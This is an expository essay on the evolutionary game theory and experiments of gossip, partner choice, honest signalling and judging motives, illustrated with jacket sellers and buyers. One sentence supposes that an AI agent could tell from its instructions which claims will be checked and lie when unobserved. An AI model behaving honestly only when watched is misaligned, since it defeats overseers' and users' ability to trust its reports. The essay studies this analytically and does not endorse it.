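Suppose a speaker tells a listener about a target in a donation game, where helping gives the target *b* = 3 and takes *c* = 1 from the listener. The target is cooperative, and the listener will help only if it believes so. The speaker is an ally of both, with a stake of 0.5 in each one's payoff. If the speaker tells the truth, the listener helps and the speaker gains 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1. If it lies, the listener refuses and nobody gains anything, so the speaker does better by telling the truth.

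Now suppose the target is the speaker's rival, so the speaker's stake in the target is −0.5. Telling the truth would give the speaker 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5 × 3 = −2. Calling the target a cheat avoids that loss, so slander is worth 2 to the speaker.

The same arithmetic applies when the target really is a cheat. These are the speaker's gains from telling the truth instead of lying:

| Speaker | Target is cooperative | Target is a cheat |
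|---|---|---|
| Ally of both | 1 | −1 |
| Ally of the listener, rival of the target | −2 | 2 |

The ally praises the target in both cases, and the rival condemns it in both. For any fixed stakes in this game, a speaker that cares only about those stakes says the same thing whatever the target is like. Telling the truth about a cooperative target benefits the speaker if V(target) × *b* is greater than V(listener) × *c*, and telling the truth about a cheat benefits it if V(target) × *b* is smaller. The speaker's report may happen to be true, but a listener that understood the speaker's position would learn nothing from it.

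Gossip is more informative when the listener's best move depends on what the target is like. In a stag hunt, for example, a speaker that benefits when the listener does well, and has no stake in how the target does, gains from telling the truth whether the target cooperates or cheats.

A buyer looking for a jacket is in a similar position, because it gains if the seller is honest and loses if not. Another buyer's agent that wishes it well has good reason to tell it the truth about sellers, unless they both want the last jacket. A rival seller has good reason to call every competitor dishonest. So a listener should want to know who is speaking as well as what they say.

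### People with a reason to lie

Early experiments on gossip gave people little reason to lie. *The Role of Gossip in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Pan, 2021) describes a 2007 experiment by Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues in which players of a cooperation game sent each other short written comments about other players. The comments conveyed reputations successfully, and players cooperated more with those who had good ones. But Testori and colleagues point out that players cooperated less when they relied on gossip than when they could see others' conduct directly. In a follow-up, where gossip reflected a player's complete record, they cooperated more. That suggests the main weakness in the first experiment was incomplete information rather than lying.

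Kim Peters and Miguel Fonseca later had some gossipers compete. Giardini and colleagues report that competition doubled how often they lied, although the lies had no discernible effect on trust. Most of the lies were meant to help the listener, for example by exaggerating how well or badly someone had behaved. But gossipers lied more to members of another group when the truth would have helped them, as the analysis of stakes predicts.

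In *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, Samu and Takács (2021) gave gossipers a direct reason to slander others. They recruited 234 students in Budapest to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. Players earned 1,500 forints each if both cooperated and 500 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 2,000 and the other nothing.

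After five rounds without communication, players could send another player a happy, neutral or sad face about a third. They also privately scored one another's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. Players' earnings rose or fell with the difference between their own average score and the scores of a small group of rivals. Each point was worth 20 forints in half the sessions and 2 in the other half.

Players sent more negative messages about rivals than about others. Making each point worth ten times as much did not measurably increase this bias. Otherwise, messages mostly matched how the target had behaved, and listeners adjusted their scores accordingly. In every version of the experiment, players cooperated more with those who had cooperated before, so reputations were still useful even though the lies distorted them.

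Cooperation rose from 39 percent before gossip began to 52 percent in the first round with it, then fell to 30 percent by the last round. It averaged 44 percent when reputation was worth more and 32 percent when it was worth less. So players who competed harder to look trustworthy cooperated more on average, but they still slandered their rivals, which served the same purpose.

### Second opinions and social bonds

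Samu and Takács also tested two possible remedies. In some sessions, players could check a message by asking a second person about the same target. In others, the receiver could send a message back to the sender, which was meant to create a bond between them.

When reputation was worth little, letting players ask for a second opinion removed the detectable bias against rivals, but the bias returned when reputation was worth more. Cooperation averaged 31 percent with second opinions, compared with 42 percent in sessions with neither remedy. Players often received conflicting reports, and they trusted one another less, giving average scores of 37.5 instead of 47.9. Samu and Takács ran only four sessions of each kind, so differences between groups of students may explain part of this gap, but the experiment provides no evidence that more checking leads to more cooperation.

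A second report is most useful when the two sources have different reasons to lie. If two speakers each slander a target one time in five, independently, both will slander it only one time in 25. If both are the target's rivals, they may slander it together, and the second report adds little.

Exchanging messages did not help much either. Positive messages raised a target's score by more, but cooperation averaged 40 percent, about the same as without the remedy. Samu and Takács acknowledge that this was a weak test of social bonds, because two strangers who send each other faces on a screen are unlikely to become friends. The analysis of stakes also suggests that friendship is an unreliable remedy, because it can make a speaker more truthful to a friend but also gives it a reason to cover up a friend's bad behaviour.

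An earlier experiment, *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, changed the value of reputation itself. Neither limiting the supply of reputation points nor tying money to them sustained cooperation in the long run, but doing both raised it for a while.

### Punishing false reports

Punishment directly reduces what a speaker can expect to gain from lying. In the example above, slandering a rival was worth 2. If others discover the lie with probability *p* and then impose a loss *F*, slander is no longer worthwhile when the expected loss, *pF*, is greater than 2. If they discover one lie in ten, the loss has to be more than 20, which is over six times the value of a favour (3).

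Without such a penalty, liars may do better than honest gossipers. Kawakatsu and colleagues cite several models, including a 2004 model by Mayuko Nakamaru and Masakado Kawata, in which dishonest gossip can outperform honest gossip under some conditions but tends to undermine cooperation.

One mild penalty is to stop believing the liar. Players in Samu and Takács's experiment ignored negative messages from people with bad reputations and gave more weight to those from people with better ones. This gives speakers a reason to protect their reputations. But it also means slander does most harm when it comes from a trusted speaker, much as a seller's lie is less likely to draw a complaint when the seller has a good rating.

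Fonseca and Peters reported in 2021 that people are adept at detecting gossipers' lies but may not reward honesty. In Samu and Takács's experiment, players who could have gossiped but stayed silent lost about four points of reputation, while those who sent a message gained a little, whether or not the message was accurate.

Retaliation by the target is an even riskier way to keep gossip true. Wu and colleagues note that people who learn who spoke badly of them may punish or exclude the speaker. A cheat has as much reason to do this as an innocent target, so fear of retaliation can suppress true warnings along with slander. A punisher who wants to discourage only lies has to know what the target really did.

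### Good behaviour towards those who talk

Gossiping takes effort, and much of the benefit goes to the listener, so it is not obvious why anyone does it. Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the evolution of gossip*, propose that gossipers benefit because others treat them well. Their simulated agents play a cooperation game, talk about one another and copy more successful strategies. Gossip makes reputations easier to learn, so more agents consider reputation when deciding whom to help. A good reputation then becomes worth having, and agents can earn one by cooperating with those likely to spread the word. Gossipers therefore receive more cooperation, which leads other agents to copy them.

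CDDRL's *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation*, a summary of the work, reports that agents tended to abandon the strategies of helping everyone and of refusing everyone. They also tended to abandon a strategy called "reverse opportunist", in which an agent cooperates only with agents that don't gossip, and so behaves well where doing so helps its reputation least.

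This is evidence that gossip can favour conduct that depends on the audience. In the model, agents behave better towards gossipers to improve their own reputations, so the benefit of good behaviour depends on who receives it. A seller following the same logic would send good jackets to customers who write reviews and leaky ones to customers who never do. The reviews would be truthful but would mislead other customers. Accurate gossip doesn't prevent this, because the reviewers have nothing bad to report.

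In the model reported by Stanford University (2024), cooperation thrived only when gossipers' information was accurate. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, however, agents could sometimes cooperate better with biased gossip. The two models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from them how much false gossip a real population could tolerate.

The spread of gossip also makes it harder to notice agents that treat only gossipers well. When few agents gossip, such an agent often treats others badly, and anyone who could compare its dealings would see the pattern. Once nearly everyone gossips, it treats nearly everyone well, so it looks just like an agent that would treat them well whether or not they gossiped. An observer could tell the two apart only by watching how they treat someone who can't or won't tell others about it.

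## Does competition to be chosen as a partner reward character or display?

In most of the models so far, agents meet at random, and each can only help or refuse whoever it meets. But a buyer's agent that hears that a seller's jackets leak can buy from someone else. When agents can choose their partners, a seller has to look better than its rivals. That may favour honest sellers or sellers that are good at looking honest.

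### Choosing and leaving

In the 1990s the biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed that many animals deal with one another like traders in a market. They offer different things and choose their partners, and supply and demand determine how much each gives in return. Female baboons, for example, groom a mother in exchange for access to her infant, and lower-ranking females must groom longer, as Roberts, Raihani and colleagues recount in *The benefits of being seen to help others* (2021).

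Leaving a cheat has different consequences from refusing to help it. Under image scoring, a donor that refuses to help a cheat gets a bad score itself, which *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls the rule's Achilles heel. A buyer that leaves a dishonest seller buys from another, so observers have no refusal to count against it. Rewarding a good partner also takes less sacrifice. In the donation game, somebody has to give up *c* to reward a helper, but a buyer that picks a good seller gets a good jacket. Similarly, *Why humans might help strangers* points out that among people, a partnership that benefits both sides can repay a helper without the chooser giving anything up.

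Being deserted affects a partner much as defection would, as Hammerstein and Noë observed in *Biological trade and markets* (2016), but the deserted partner can lose far more than one favour. Suppose a lie gains the liar 1. If the liar would lose a single favour worth 3 on being discovered, it gains on average from lying whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three, but if it would lose a regular customer worth 30, the chance has to be below one in thirty. The threat of losing a partner therefore makes strategic agents honest about things that are harder to check, though not about things that nobody can check.

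Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, simulated agents that contribute to a common pot, share the proceeds and can be excluded from groups. Each group's fixed members used experience and gossip to choose the rest. In groups of four with plenty of gossip, cooperation fell in steps as the number of fixed members rose, and it disappeared when all four were fixed and there was no choice of members.

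Giardini and Vilone also let agents mishear gossip. In groups of four, cooperators survived even when agents misheard almost half of the good reports as bad. Mishearing bad reports as good did more damage, because it let cheats into several groups at once. These were random mistakes rather than slander, but the results suggest that cooperation can survive in a suspicious population. Suspicion still harms honest agents that others wrongly exclude, which gives those agents a reason to look for a way to prove their honesty.

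### Competing to look generous

One way to be chosen as a partner is to be conspicuously generous. In 1998 the biologist Gilbert Roberts proposed that animals and people compete to be more generous than their rivals because the most generous get the best partners. He called this competitive altruism. Competitors first help others at a loss while potential partners watch, then recover the loss through the partnerships they win. An agent in the donation game only needs a good reputation, but an agent competing for partners needs a better reputation than its rivals, so the amount of help can escalate.

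*Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that fits this pattern. Among the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert, women hunt small animals and share the meat at a common hearth. The better hunters give away a larger proportion of their catch and often take little home. They don't receive more meat in return, but generous women tend to hunt with each other, and the women say that sharing builds trust. Trust matters because a mother who goes hunting needs to know that someone will watch her children.

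Whether competition benefits the chooser depends on what agents compete over. Buyers gain when sellers compete by cutting prices, whatever the sellers' motives, but when sellers compete by giving to charity, buyers gain only if a donation predicts something about the product. Roberts and colleagues draw a similar line between biological markets, where the offer itself benefits the chooser, and signalling, where the offer conveys information and may benefit nobody. They cite experiments in which people paid into a common fund even when their contribution made no difference to whether the group reached its target, apparently because they wanted others to see them contributing.

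### What a display has to cost

A display is informative if honest agents find it worth making and dishonest ones do not. Let *c* be the cost of the display, *H* what an honest agent gains from being trusted, and *D* what a dishonest agent gains from being trusted. The display separates the two types if

c < H

c > D

Suppose buyers trust any seller that publicly gives $60 to charity. A trusted honest seller earns an extra $100 over the season, because its customers come back. A trusted dishonest seller earns an extra $40 before buyers learn that it is dishonest. The honest seller gains $40 by donating, and the dishonest one would lose $20, so only honest sellers donate.

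Now suppose word travels more slowly, so that a dishonest seller earns $80 before its customers give up on it. With all else unchanged, the dishonest seller now gains $20 by donating. Every seller donates, so buyers learn nothing from a donation. If half of all sellers are honest, half of the donors are honest too.

Buyers could tell honest and dishonest sellers apart again by trusting only those that give $90. Dishonest sellers would drop out, but honest ones would keep only $10 of the $100 that trust is worth to them. If a dishonest seller could earn $100 or more, buyers couldn't use donations to tell the two apart. Displays can therefore escalate without buyers learning anything new, because honest sellers have to give more and more to stand out.

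Roberts and colleagues prefer the term "honest signalling" to "costly signalling", because cost alone doesn't keep a signal honest. The display must be worth more to one type than to the other, or cost one type less, in which case each inequality uses that type's own cost. For example, a money-back guarantee might cost an honest seller $5 in refunds and a seller of leaky jackets $120. Even if trust is worth $100 to both, only the honest seller gains by offering the guarantee. A guarantee is a better signal than a donation because its cost depends on whether the jacket leaks. It stops working if buyers never notice the leak, since they then never ask for their money back.

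### When help is bait

Barclay and colleagues built a model in which helping serves as the display. A sender can first help a receiver, which lowers the sender's payoff by *c* and raises the receiver's by *b*. The receiver then decides whether to trust the sender. Without trust, both earn *P*. If the sender repays the trust, both earn *R*. If the sender betrays it, the sender earns *T* and the receiver earns *S*.

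The sender also has a stake *V* in the receiver, as speakers did in the analysis of gossip, so it gains *V* whenever the receiver gains 1. It will repay trust if

V > (T − R)/(R − S)

Help is an honest signal if trustworthy senders, with stake *V*ₜ, find it worthwhile and untrustworthy ones, with stake *V*ᵤ, do not:

Vₜ(b + R − P) + (R − P) > c > Vᵤ(b + S − P) + (T − P)

These are the same two conditions as before. The left side is what a sender gains by helping and then repaying trust, and the right side is what a sender gains by helping and then betraying it.

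Suppose *P* is 0, *R* is 1, *S* is −1 and *b* is 1, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1.6. If betrayal yields 1.5, a sender honors trust when its stake is above 0.25. The table shows the net gain from helping rather than staying out, for an ally with a stake of 0.5 and a stranger with no stake.

| Sender | Betrayal earns 1.5 | Betrayal earns 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0.4, by repaying trust | 0.4, by repaying trust |
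| Stranger | −0.1, so it does not help | 0.2, by betraying trust |

When betrayal earns 1.5, only the ally helps, so the receiver can safely trust a helper. When betrayal earns 1.8, the stranger also helps, to win the receiver's trust and then betray it, and the receiver can't tell the stranger's help from the ally's. If most senders are strangers, a receiver that trusts every helper loses more from betrayals than it gains from allies.

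Rivals can be harder to deter than strangers because they benefit from the harm they do. Suppose betrayal earns the sender 1.5 again, but the receiver loses 2 instead of 1. A rival that gains 1 for every 1 the receiver loses would sacrifice as much as 2.5 to be trusted. If the help required were large enough to deter this rival, it would also deter every ally with a stake below 0.75. So where a betrayal could do great harm, a gift is poor evidence of good intentions unless it is very large.

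In this model the help is a display, because the ally gives up more than the receiver gains and would not help if trust didn't follow. Barclay and colleagues show that help can work as a signal even if it is useless to the receiver, like flowers in courtship. But the help can reveal something real about the ally, because the ally honors trust in the last move of the game, when no one can punish a betrayal. Honoring trust then is closer to dispositional honesty than anything in the reputation models.

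A stake is specific to one relationship, so help shows that the sender values this receiver, but the sender may not value anyone else. A seller that depends on one large customer might send that customer generous gifts and deal with it fairly even when unobserved, yet sell leaky jackets to everybody else.

### Taking away the audience and the choice

*Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (Barclay and Willer, 2007) tested whether people compete to look generous by removing first the choice of partner and then the audience. Players in pairs could each give up to $10. The experimenters doubled the gifts and divided the total equally, then matched one of the two with a third player. Some pairs knew that the third player would see what they gave and choose between them. For other pairs the match was random, and the third player learned about the gifts in some cases but not in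 others.

People gave more when the third player could choose, and third players more often chose the more generous of the two. But observers were more sceptical of generosity when the giver had most to gain, and Barclay and Willer concluded that people sometimes fake the signal. The inequalities predict this, because a larger prize for being chosen raises *D*, so a gift that used to deter dishonest players may no longer do so.

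Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, repeated the comparison with 2,253 people recruited online. One player divided 50 cents with a stranger, either equally or by keeping 45. A second player, who had 50 cents of their own, could spend up to 45 to compensate the victim of an unfair split. Other second players, picked at random, could spend the money only to fine the unfair player. A bystander with 30 cents could then entrust any of it to the second player. The experimenters tripled that sum, and the second player decided how much to return.

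Second players spent about 5 cents more when the bystander would know what they had done than when nobody would. When the bystander could also choose between two of them, they spent about 8 cents more than when unseen, but the extra 3 cents was too small to distinguish from chance. So having an audience clearly made people more generous, but adding competition may not have increased their generosity further. Batistoni and colleagues suggest that the prize explains why this result differed from that of the 2007 experiment. In 2007 a chosen player received new money straight away, whereas here a bystander could choose a player and then send nothing.

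Bystanders still relied on the signal, choosing the more generous of two potential partners 63 times out of 65 when the two had spent different amounts on helping. They chose the heavier punisher only 36 times out of 56, which makes sense because a fine can come from spite as well as from fairness. People who had spent more on helping were more trustworthy, and each extra 10 cents of help went with a return about nine percentage points higher. On average, though, second players returned a third of the tripled sum, so bystanders roughly broke even.

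The analysis of trustworthiness pooled players who had been seen with players who had not, so it does not show whether help given to win a partner predicts honesty as well as help given in private does. A 2008 study by the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer gives some reason to doubt that it does. They used a questionnaire to sort people into egoists and altruists before a sharing game. Altruists shared about as much whether or not someone who could reward them would find out, but egoists shared more when someone would. An audience therefore made the two types look more alike. Egoists also gave more to people who had been generous in private, which suggests they judged motives as well as amounts.

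Competition can also affect what people say about each other. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (2021), Giardini, Vilone and colleagues had 160 students in Valencia play two series of games with a common pot, each followed by five minutes of gossip. Two leaders then picked teams for a final game. In half the sessions, only the team that contributed more was paid for that game. Students in those sessions contributed more from the start and did not cut back as the final game approached. Those who contributed most also sent a larger share of truthful messages.

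Giardini and colleagues credit partner choice with both effects, but leaders picked teams in every session. The sessions differed in the competition between teams, which gave leaders a stronger reason to want good members. How much students contributed was also only weakly linked to their truthfulness, accounting for about 6 percent of the variation across all sessions in how often their messages were true.

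### Fair shares or bigger displays

In *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued that partner choice gave people a real sense of fairness. Suppose two partners earn 10 together and the first offers the second 3. If the second can easily find someone who offers 4, it will leave unless the first offers more. Offers stop rising at 5, because a partner that gave away more would do better with someone who asked for less. On this view competition leads to an equal split, whereas the theory of competitive altruism predicts that offers keep growing.

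Some evidence suggests that this competition rewards character. Roberts and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred partners who made more generous offers, a preference that could lead to fair splits. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, found that people preferred a poor but fair partner to a rich but stingy one, especially when wealth was liable to change. They were looking for willingness to share, which a large gift from a rich partner doesn't necessarily show.

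The equal split depends on both sides having equally good alternatives. If a hundred sellers compete for ten buyers, the same process gives the buyers most of the 10 being split, just as it makes low-ranking baboons groom for longer. The equal split also depends on partners seeing what they get. A partner can tell an offer of 3 from an offer of 5, but a buyer can't see whether a jacket will leak. Competition can therefore push sellers towards fair prices, which buyers can see, while also pushing them to make donations and friendly admissions about stiff zips instead of making jackets waterproof.

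Baumard, André and Sperber argue that the most efficient way to keep a good moral reputation may be to be genuinely moral, because people who behave well only when watched will sometimes misjudge whether anyone is watching. Exclusion strengthens the argument because it makes the penalty for each mistake large. If an agent gains 1 from each lie but loses 30 when a customer leaves, lying whenever it thinks itself unobserved benefits it only if it is right more than 29 times in 30. People probably aren't that reliable, but an AI agent might be if it can tell from its instructions or surroundings which of its claims anyone will check.

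## What changes when agents judge motives as well as deeds?

Motives matter to a partner because they help predict conduct in situations that haven't come up yet. For example, two sellers have each described fifty jackets truthfully. Before every listing, one of them worked out how much a false claim would earn and how likely buyers were to notice it, while the other never made that calculation. Their records are identical, but they may behave differently when lying about the fifty-first jacket would be unusually profitable. A buyer can anticipate this if it knows how each seller makes its decisions, but not from the records alone.

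The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that someone who makes amends out of calculation deserves distrust, because the same calculation may lead that person to cheat when nobody is likely to find out. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) turned this idea into a model called the envelope game. In its everyday example, a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper impresses us, while one who first asks how many pages it has makes us a little suspicious, even if both end up doing the work.

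### The envelope game

The game has two players, here a seller and a buyer, who may deal with each other many times. Each round has four steps:

1. An envelope arrives containing the seller's temptation to cheat in this round. It is low with probability *p*, which is more than one half, and otherwise high.
2. The seller decides whether to open the envelope.
3. The seller cooperates or cheats.
4. The buyer, who has seen both of the seller's choices, continues or ends the relationship. If the buyer continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

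When the seller cooperates, it earns *a* and the buyer earns *b*. When it cheats, it earns c(low) or c(high), both more than *a*, and the buyer's payoff is *d*, which is negative. Hoffman and colleagues also assume that pb + (1 − p)d is below zero, so a buyer would rather have no seller than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

Suppose the buyer leaves as soon as the seller opens an envelope. Cooperating without looking is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, if

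a/(1 − w) ≥ p × c(low) + (1 − p) × c(high)

The left side is what the seller can expect to earn from the whole relationship, and the right side is what it would earn, on average, by cheating once. The right side is an average because a seller that looks has already lost the buyer, so it may as well cheat no matter what it finds.

Now suppose the buyer doesn't mind looking and leaves only when the seller cheats. A seller that always looks and always cooperates has to resist even the high temptation after seeing it, which requires

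a/(1 − w) ≥ c(high)

This is harder to satisfy. Between the two conditions lies a range in which sellers can be trustworthy only if they don't look.

For example, let *p* and *w* both be 0.8, and let cooperation earn each side 1. Cheating earns the seller 2 when the temptation is low and 12 when it is high, and leaves the buyer with −5. The relationship lasts five rounds on average, so it is worth 5 to a cooperative seller. Cheating without knowing what is in the envelope earns 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 on average, which is less than 5, but a seller that looks will sometimes see a 12. The seller's total earnings depend on what makes the buyer leave:

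| Seller's strategy | Buyer leaves if the seller looks | Buyer leaves only if the seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Looks and always cooperates | 1 | 5 |
| Looks and cheats only when the temptation is high | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Always cheats | 4 | 4 |

If buyers judge only deeds, a seller's best strategy is to look and wait for a big temptation, but if they also judge looking, it is never to look. With these numbers, never looking is best as long as more than about 68 percent of buyers leave when they see a seller look.

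Agents don't have to reason any of this out. Hoffman and colleagues simulated sellers and buyers whose strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs, starting from 10,000 random mixtures for each of 50 values of *a*. Some populations ended up with sellers that always cheated and buyers that nearly always left. Others ended up with sellers that never looked, and enough buyers who objected to looking to keep sellers from doing it. In a third outcome, sellers that looked coexisted with sellers that didn't, because all of them cooperated and buyers left only when cheated.

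The conditions also imply that a buyer can ignore motives when no temptation is worth more to the seller than the relationship, because even a calculating seller will then cooperate. Motives also matter little when cheating does the buyer little harm, because a seller that cheats occasionally is still worth having. Scrutinizing motives is useful where large temptations are rare and giving in to them does serious damage.

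### Is a seller that never looks really honest?

In the example, a seller that never looks passes up a gain of 12 in one round out of five, even though the relationship is worth only 5. Like a dispositionally honest seller, it behaves well even when it would gain more by cheating. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that authentic altruism is possible, since people who think only about the benefit to others earn enough extra trust to make up for what they sacrifice. The disposition spreads because it benefits the agents that have it on average, even though they don't act for that benefit.

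The basic game covers only part of dispositional honesty, because the buyer always finds out when the seller cheats. In a variant, a seller who looks learns how likely the relationship is to continue. Hoffman and colleagues use this variant to suggest that people have learned or evolved not to consider who is watching, so that others can rely on them when nobody is. They cite a 2011 experiment by Lin and Ong in which players cooperated more with people who, believing that nobody could repay them, had cooperated with a third party.

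A long relationship may not be necessary either. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015) argue in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* that even when two people interact only once, a person who cooperates without looking is a more attractive partner, because not looking indicates that a large temptation won't sway them.

A buyer wants a seller that tests the jacket but doesn't investigate what it would earn by lying about it. A seller that described jackets without testing them would be no use to anyone. Hoffman and colleagues make the same point about politicians, who should think hard about how many people a war will kill but not about whether it will get them re-elected.

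All of this depends on the assumption that nobody can look while appearing not to. A seller that could open the envelope in secret would earn 8.9 from either kind of buyer, while an honest one earned 5. Hoffman and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that people who weigh what they stand to lose often reveal it by asking questions or taking longer to answer. They acknowledge that for love, one of their main applications, nobody has yet shown that people can't learn to display the emotion while still weighing what they stand to lose.

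### Cooperating without counting the cost

People admire those who don't hesitate. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which participants read about people returning a lost wallet, and they thought better of the ones who returned it immediately. The characters were fictional, though, so the study couldn't test whether people who return a wallet quickly are more honest.

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested this in two experiments with economic games. In the first, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before they decided. In the second, the experimenters measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both experiments, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Others trusted uncalculating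 cooperators more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

Observation makes motives harder to judge. If people calculate less when others can see them doing it, some of their apparent spontaneity is meant to impress observers. Apparent spontaneity was still a sign of trustworthiness in these experiments, presumably because trustworthy people were more willing to act this way.

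A later replication weakens the evidence for a link between not calculating and being trustworthy. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) repeated one central result from each of 26 papers, including this one. The original result came from 735 participants. The replication had 1,826, which should have given it a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large, but it found no statistically significant effect in the original direction. Holzmeister and colleagues caution that such a failure doesn't necessarily extend to a paper's other results. But FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt, so the link needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

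### Generosity before anyone knew it would count

A judge can also look at what someone did before they had any reason to impress others. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, compared "natural" generosity, shown without such a reason, with generosity that might have been strategic.

In the first stage, 215 Oxford students each split £8 with a stranger. A student could be "mean", keeping £7 and giving £1, or "generous", keeping £4.50 and giving £3.50. The students then played a trust game. The first player could keep the money, which left £3 for the first player and £2 for the second, or send it to the second player. The second player could then return a share, so that the first player got £5 and the second £6, or keep most of it, so that the first got £1 and the second £10. Every student played both roles, with different partners.

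Most students learned about the trust game only after splitting the £8. Some of them could then reveal their true split to the first player or stay silent, others could claim whatever they liked, and a control group could not communicate. Another group knew about the trust game from the start and could also reveal their true split or stay silent.

Generosity was a good sign of trustworthiness. Across all conditions, 80 percent of generous students returned the money, compared with 28 percent of mean ones. First players seemed to expect this. They trusted 65 percent of the time when their partner reported having been generous, 46 percent when they knew nothing, and 29 percent when their partner admitted being mean or kept silent.

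Only natural generosity that the experimenters vouched for raised trust clearly above the control group's level. Generosity that might have been strategic, or might have been a lie, did not. The pattern was strongest among "wary" players, those who pocketed the money themselves when they had the chance:

| What the first player knew about the partner | Wary players who trusted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
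| Was generous before learning of the trust game | 63% |
| Claimed to have been generous, perhaps falsely | 41% |
| Was generous, knowing the trust game would follow | 40% |

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. When Gambetta and Przepiorka compared the different kinds of generosity directly, the differences in trust could have been due to chance, and even among wary players they fell just short of statistical significance. Players who were trustworthy themselves didn't distinguish between the kinds at all.

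The payoffs gave wary players good reason for suspicion. Being generous instead of mean cost a student £2.50. Winning the first player's trust was then worth £8 to a student who planned to keep the money, but only £4 to one who planned to return it. Any cost of generosity high enough to deter dishonest students would therefore have deterred honest ones too. Students who act naturally, without knowing about the trust game, have no reason to fake generosity, so even a cheap gesture can be informative.

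Among students who knew the trust game was coming, 11 percent were generous and then kept the money, compared with 3 percent of those who didn't. The shares Gambetta and Przepiorka report imply that about two thirds of the generous students who knew about the game returned the money, compared with more than four fifths of those who didn't know. The groups were too small to establish that knowing made generosity a worse guide to who would return the money.

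A first player who trusted gained £2 if the partner returned the money and lost £2 if not, so trusting was profitable on average whenever more than half of partners were trustworthy. Gambetta and Przepiorka found that first players earned the most by trusting only partners who had been generous, even when the generosity could have been strategic, as long as nobody could lie about having been generous. Players who refused to trust a generous partner because the generosity might have been calculated therefore earned less on average.

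When students could lie, the same policy earned the least. Of the mean students who could claim anything, 60 percent said they had been generous, so 23 of the 35 claims of generosity were false. Of the 23 liars, 18 then kept the money, while 15 of the 18 students who told the truth returned it.

### When a good deed stops counting

After Hurricane Katrina, the actor Sean Penn travelled to New Orleans to help the victims. Harvard Gazette's *Playing the 'envelope game'* (2015) recalls that many people mocked him for bringing a publicist and a personal photographer. People could explain his help as a bid for publicity, so they gave him less credit for it.

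The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole analysed this kind of discounting in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). In their model, people differ in how much they care about doing good, about money and about their image, and observers see only their actions. Rewarding a good deed makes it harder to tell why people did it, so observers give them less credit for it. If the loss of credit is large enough, the reward can reduce how much good people do. Publicity also makes motives harder to judge, because it attracts people who want to be seen doing good.

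Suppose that half of all sellers are sincere and always replace a faulty jacket free of charge. The others do so only if it improves their image. If *h* is the share of sincere sellers and *m* is the share of the others who replace jackets for the sake of image, the chance that a seller who replaces a jacket is sincere is

h/(h + (1 − h)m)

When nobody else will hear about the replacement, *m* is 0 and a seller that provides one is certainly sincere. When the platform publishes every replacement and 60 percent of the insincere sellers provide them too, the chance that such a seller is sincere falls to 62.5 percent. If all the insincere sellers do so, it is 50 percent, the same as for a seller picked at random. Customers get more replacements, but a sincere seller gets less credit for the same behaviour.

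A buyer that discounts in this way is reasoning correctly. It makes a mistake only if it treats a possible concern for image as proof of bad character, since in this example a seller that replaces a jacket is always at least as likely as average to be sincere. The correct discount still weakens the reward for sincerity, so a sincere seller may look for another way to distinguish itself from the rest.

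### An honest adviser with a reason to lie

In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris showed that scrutiny can make even an honest adviser lie. In his model, the adviser has useful information and wants exactly what the listener wants, but the listener suspects that the adviser may be biased.

Suppose an adviser tests a jacket for a buyer, then either recommends it or warns against it. Half of all jackets are sound, and the test is right 90 percent of the time. Half of all advisers are honest, meaning they want the buyer to do well. The other half secretly work for the seller and recommend every jacket. The buyer eventually learns from reviews whether the jacket was sound, and reconsiders its opinion of the adviser.

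If honest advisers report their test results truthfully, the buyer should put these probabilities on an adviser's being honest:

| Advice | Jacket is sound | Jacket leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Warns against it | 100% | 100% |
| Recommends it | 47% | 9% |

Only honest advisers give warnings, so even a mistaken warning proves that an adviser is honest. Recommendations are ambiguous because both honest and biased advisers give them. When a jacket is sound, 90 out of 100 honest advisers and all 100 biased ones recommend it, so the chance that a recommendation came from an honest adviser is 90/190, or 47 percent.

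If an honest adviser's test indicates that the jacket is sound and the adviser recommends it, the buyer's trust in the adviser will average 0.9 × 47 + 0.1 × 9 = 44 percent. If the adviser instead falsely warns against the jacket, the buyer will trust the adviser completely.

The false warning harms the buyer today. If a sound jacket is worth $20 to the buyer and a leaky one costs it $20, the warning costs the buyer an average of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = $16. But suppose the adviser's advice next season would be worth $40 to a buyer that trusted it completely, and proportionately less to one that trusted it less. The extra 56 percentage points of trust are then worth about $23 to the buyer, so the adviser does more good by lying now to make the buyer listen later. With the other numbers unchanged, lying does more good whenever next season's advice would be worth more than about $28 to a fully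 trusting buyer.

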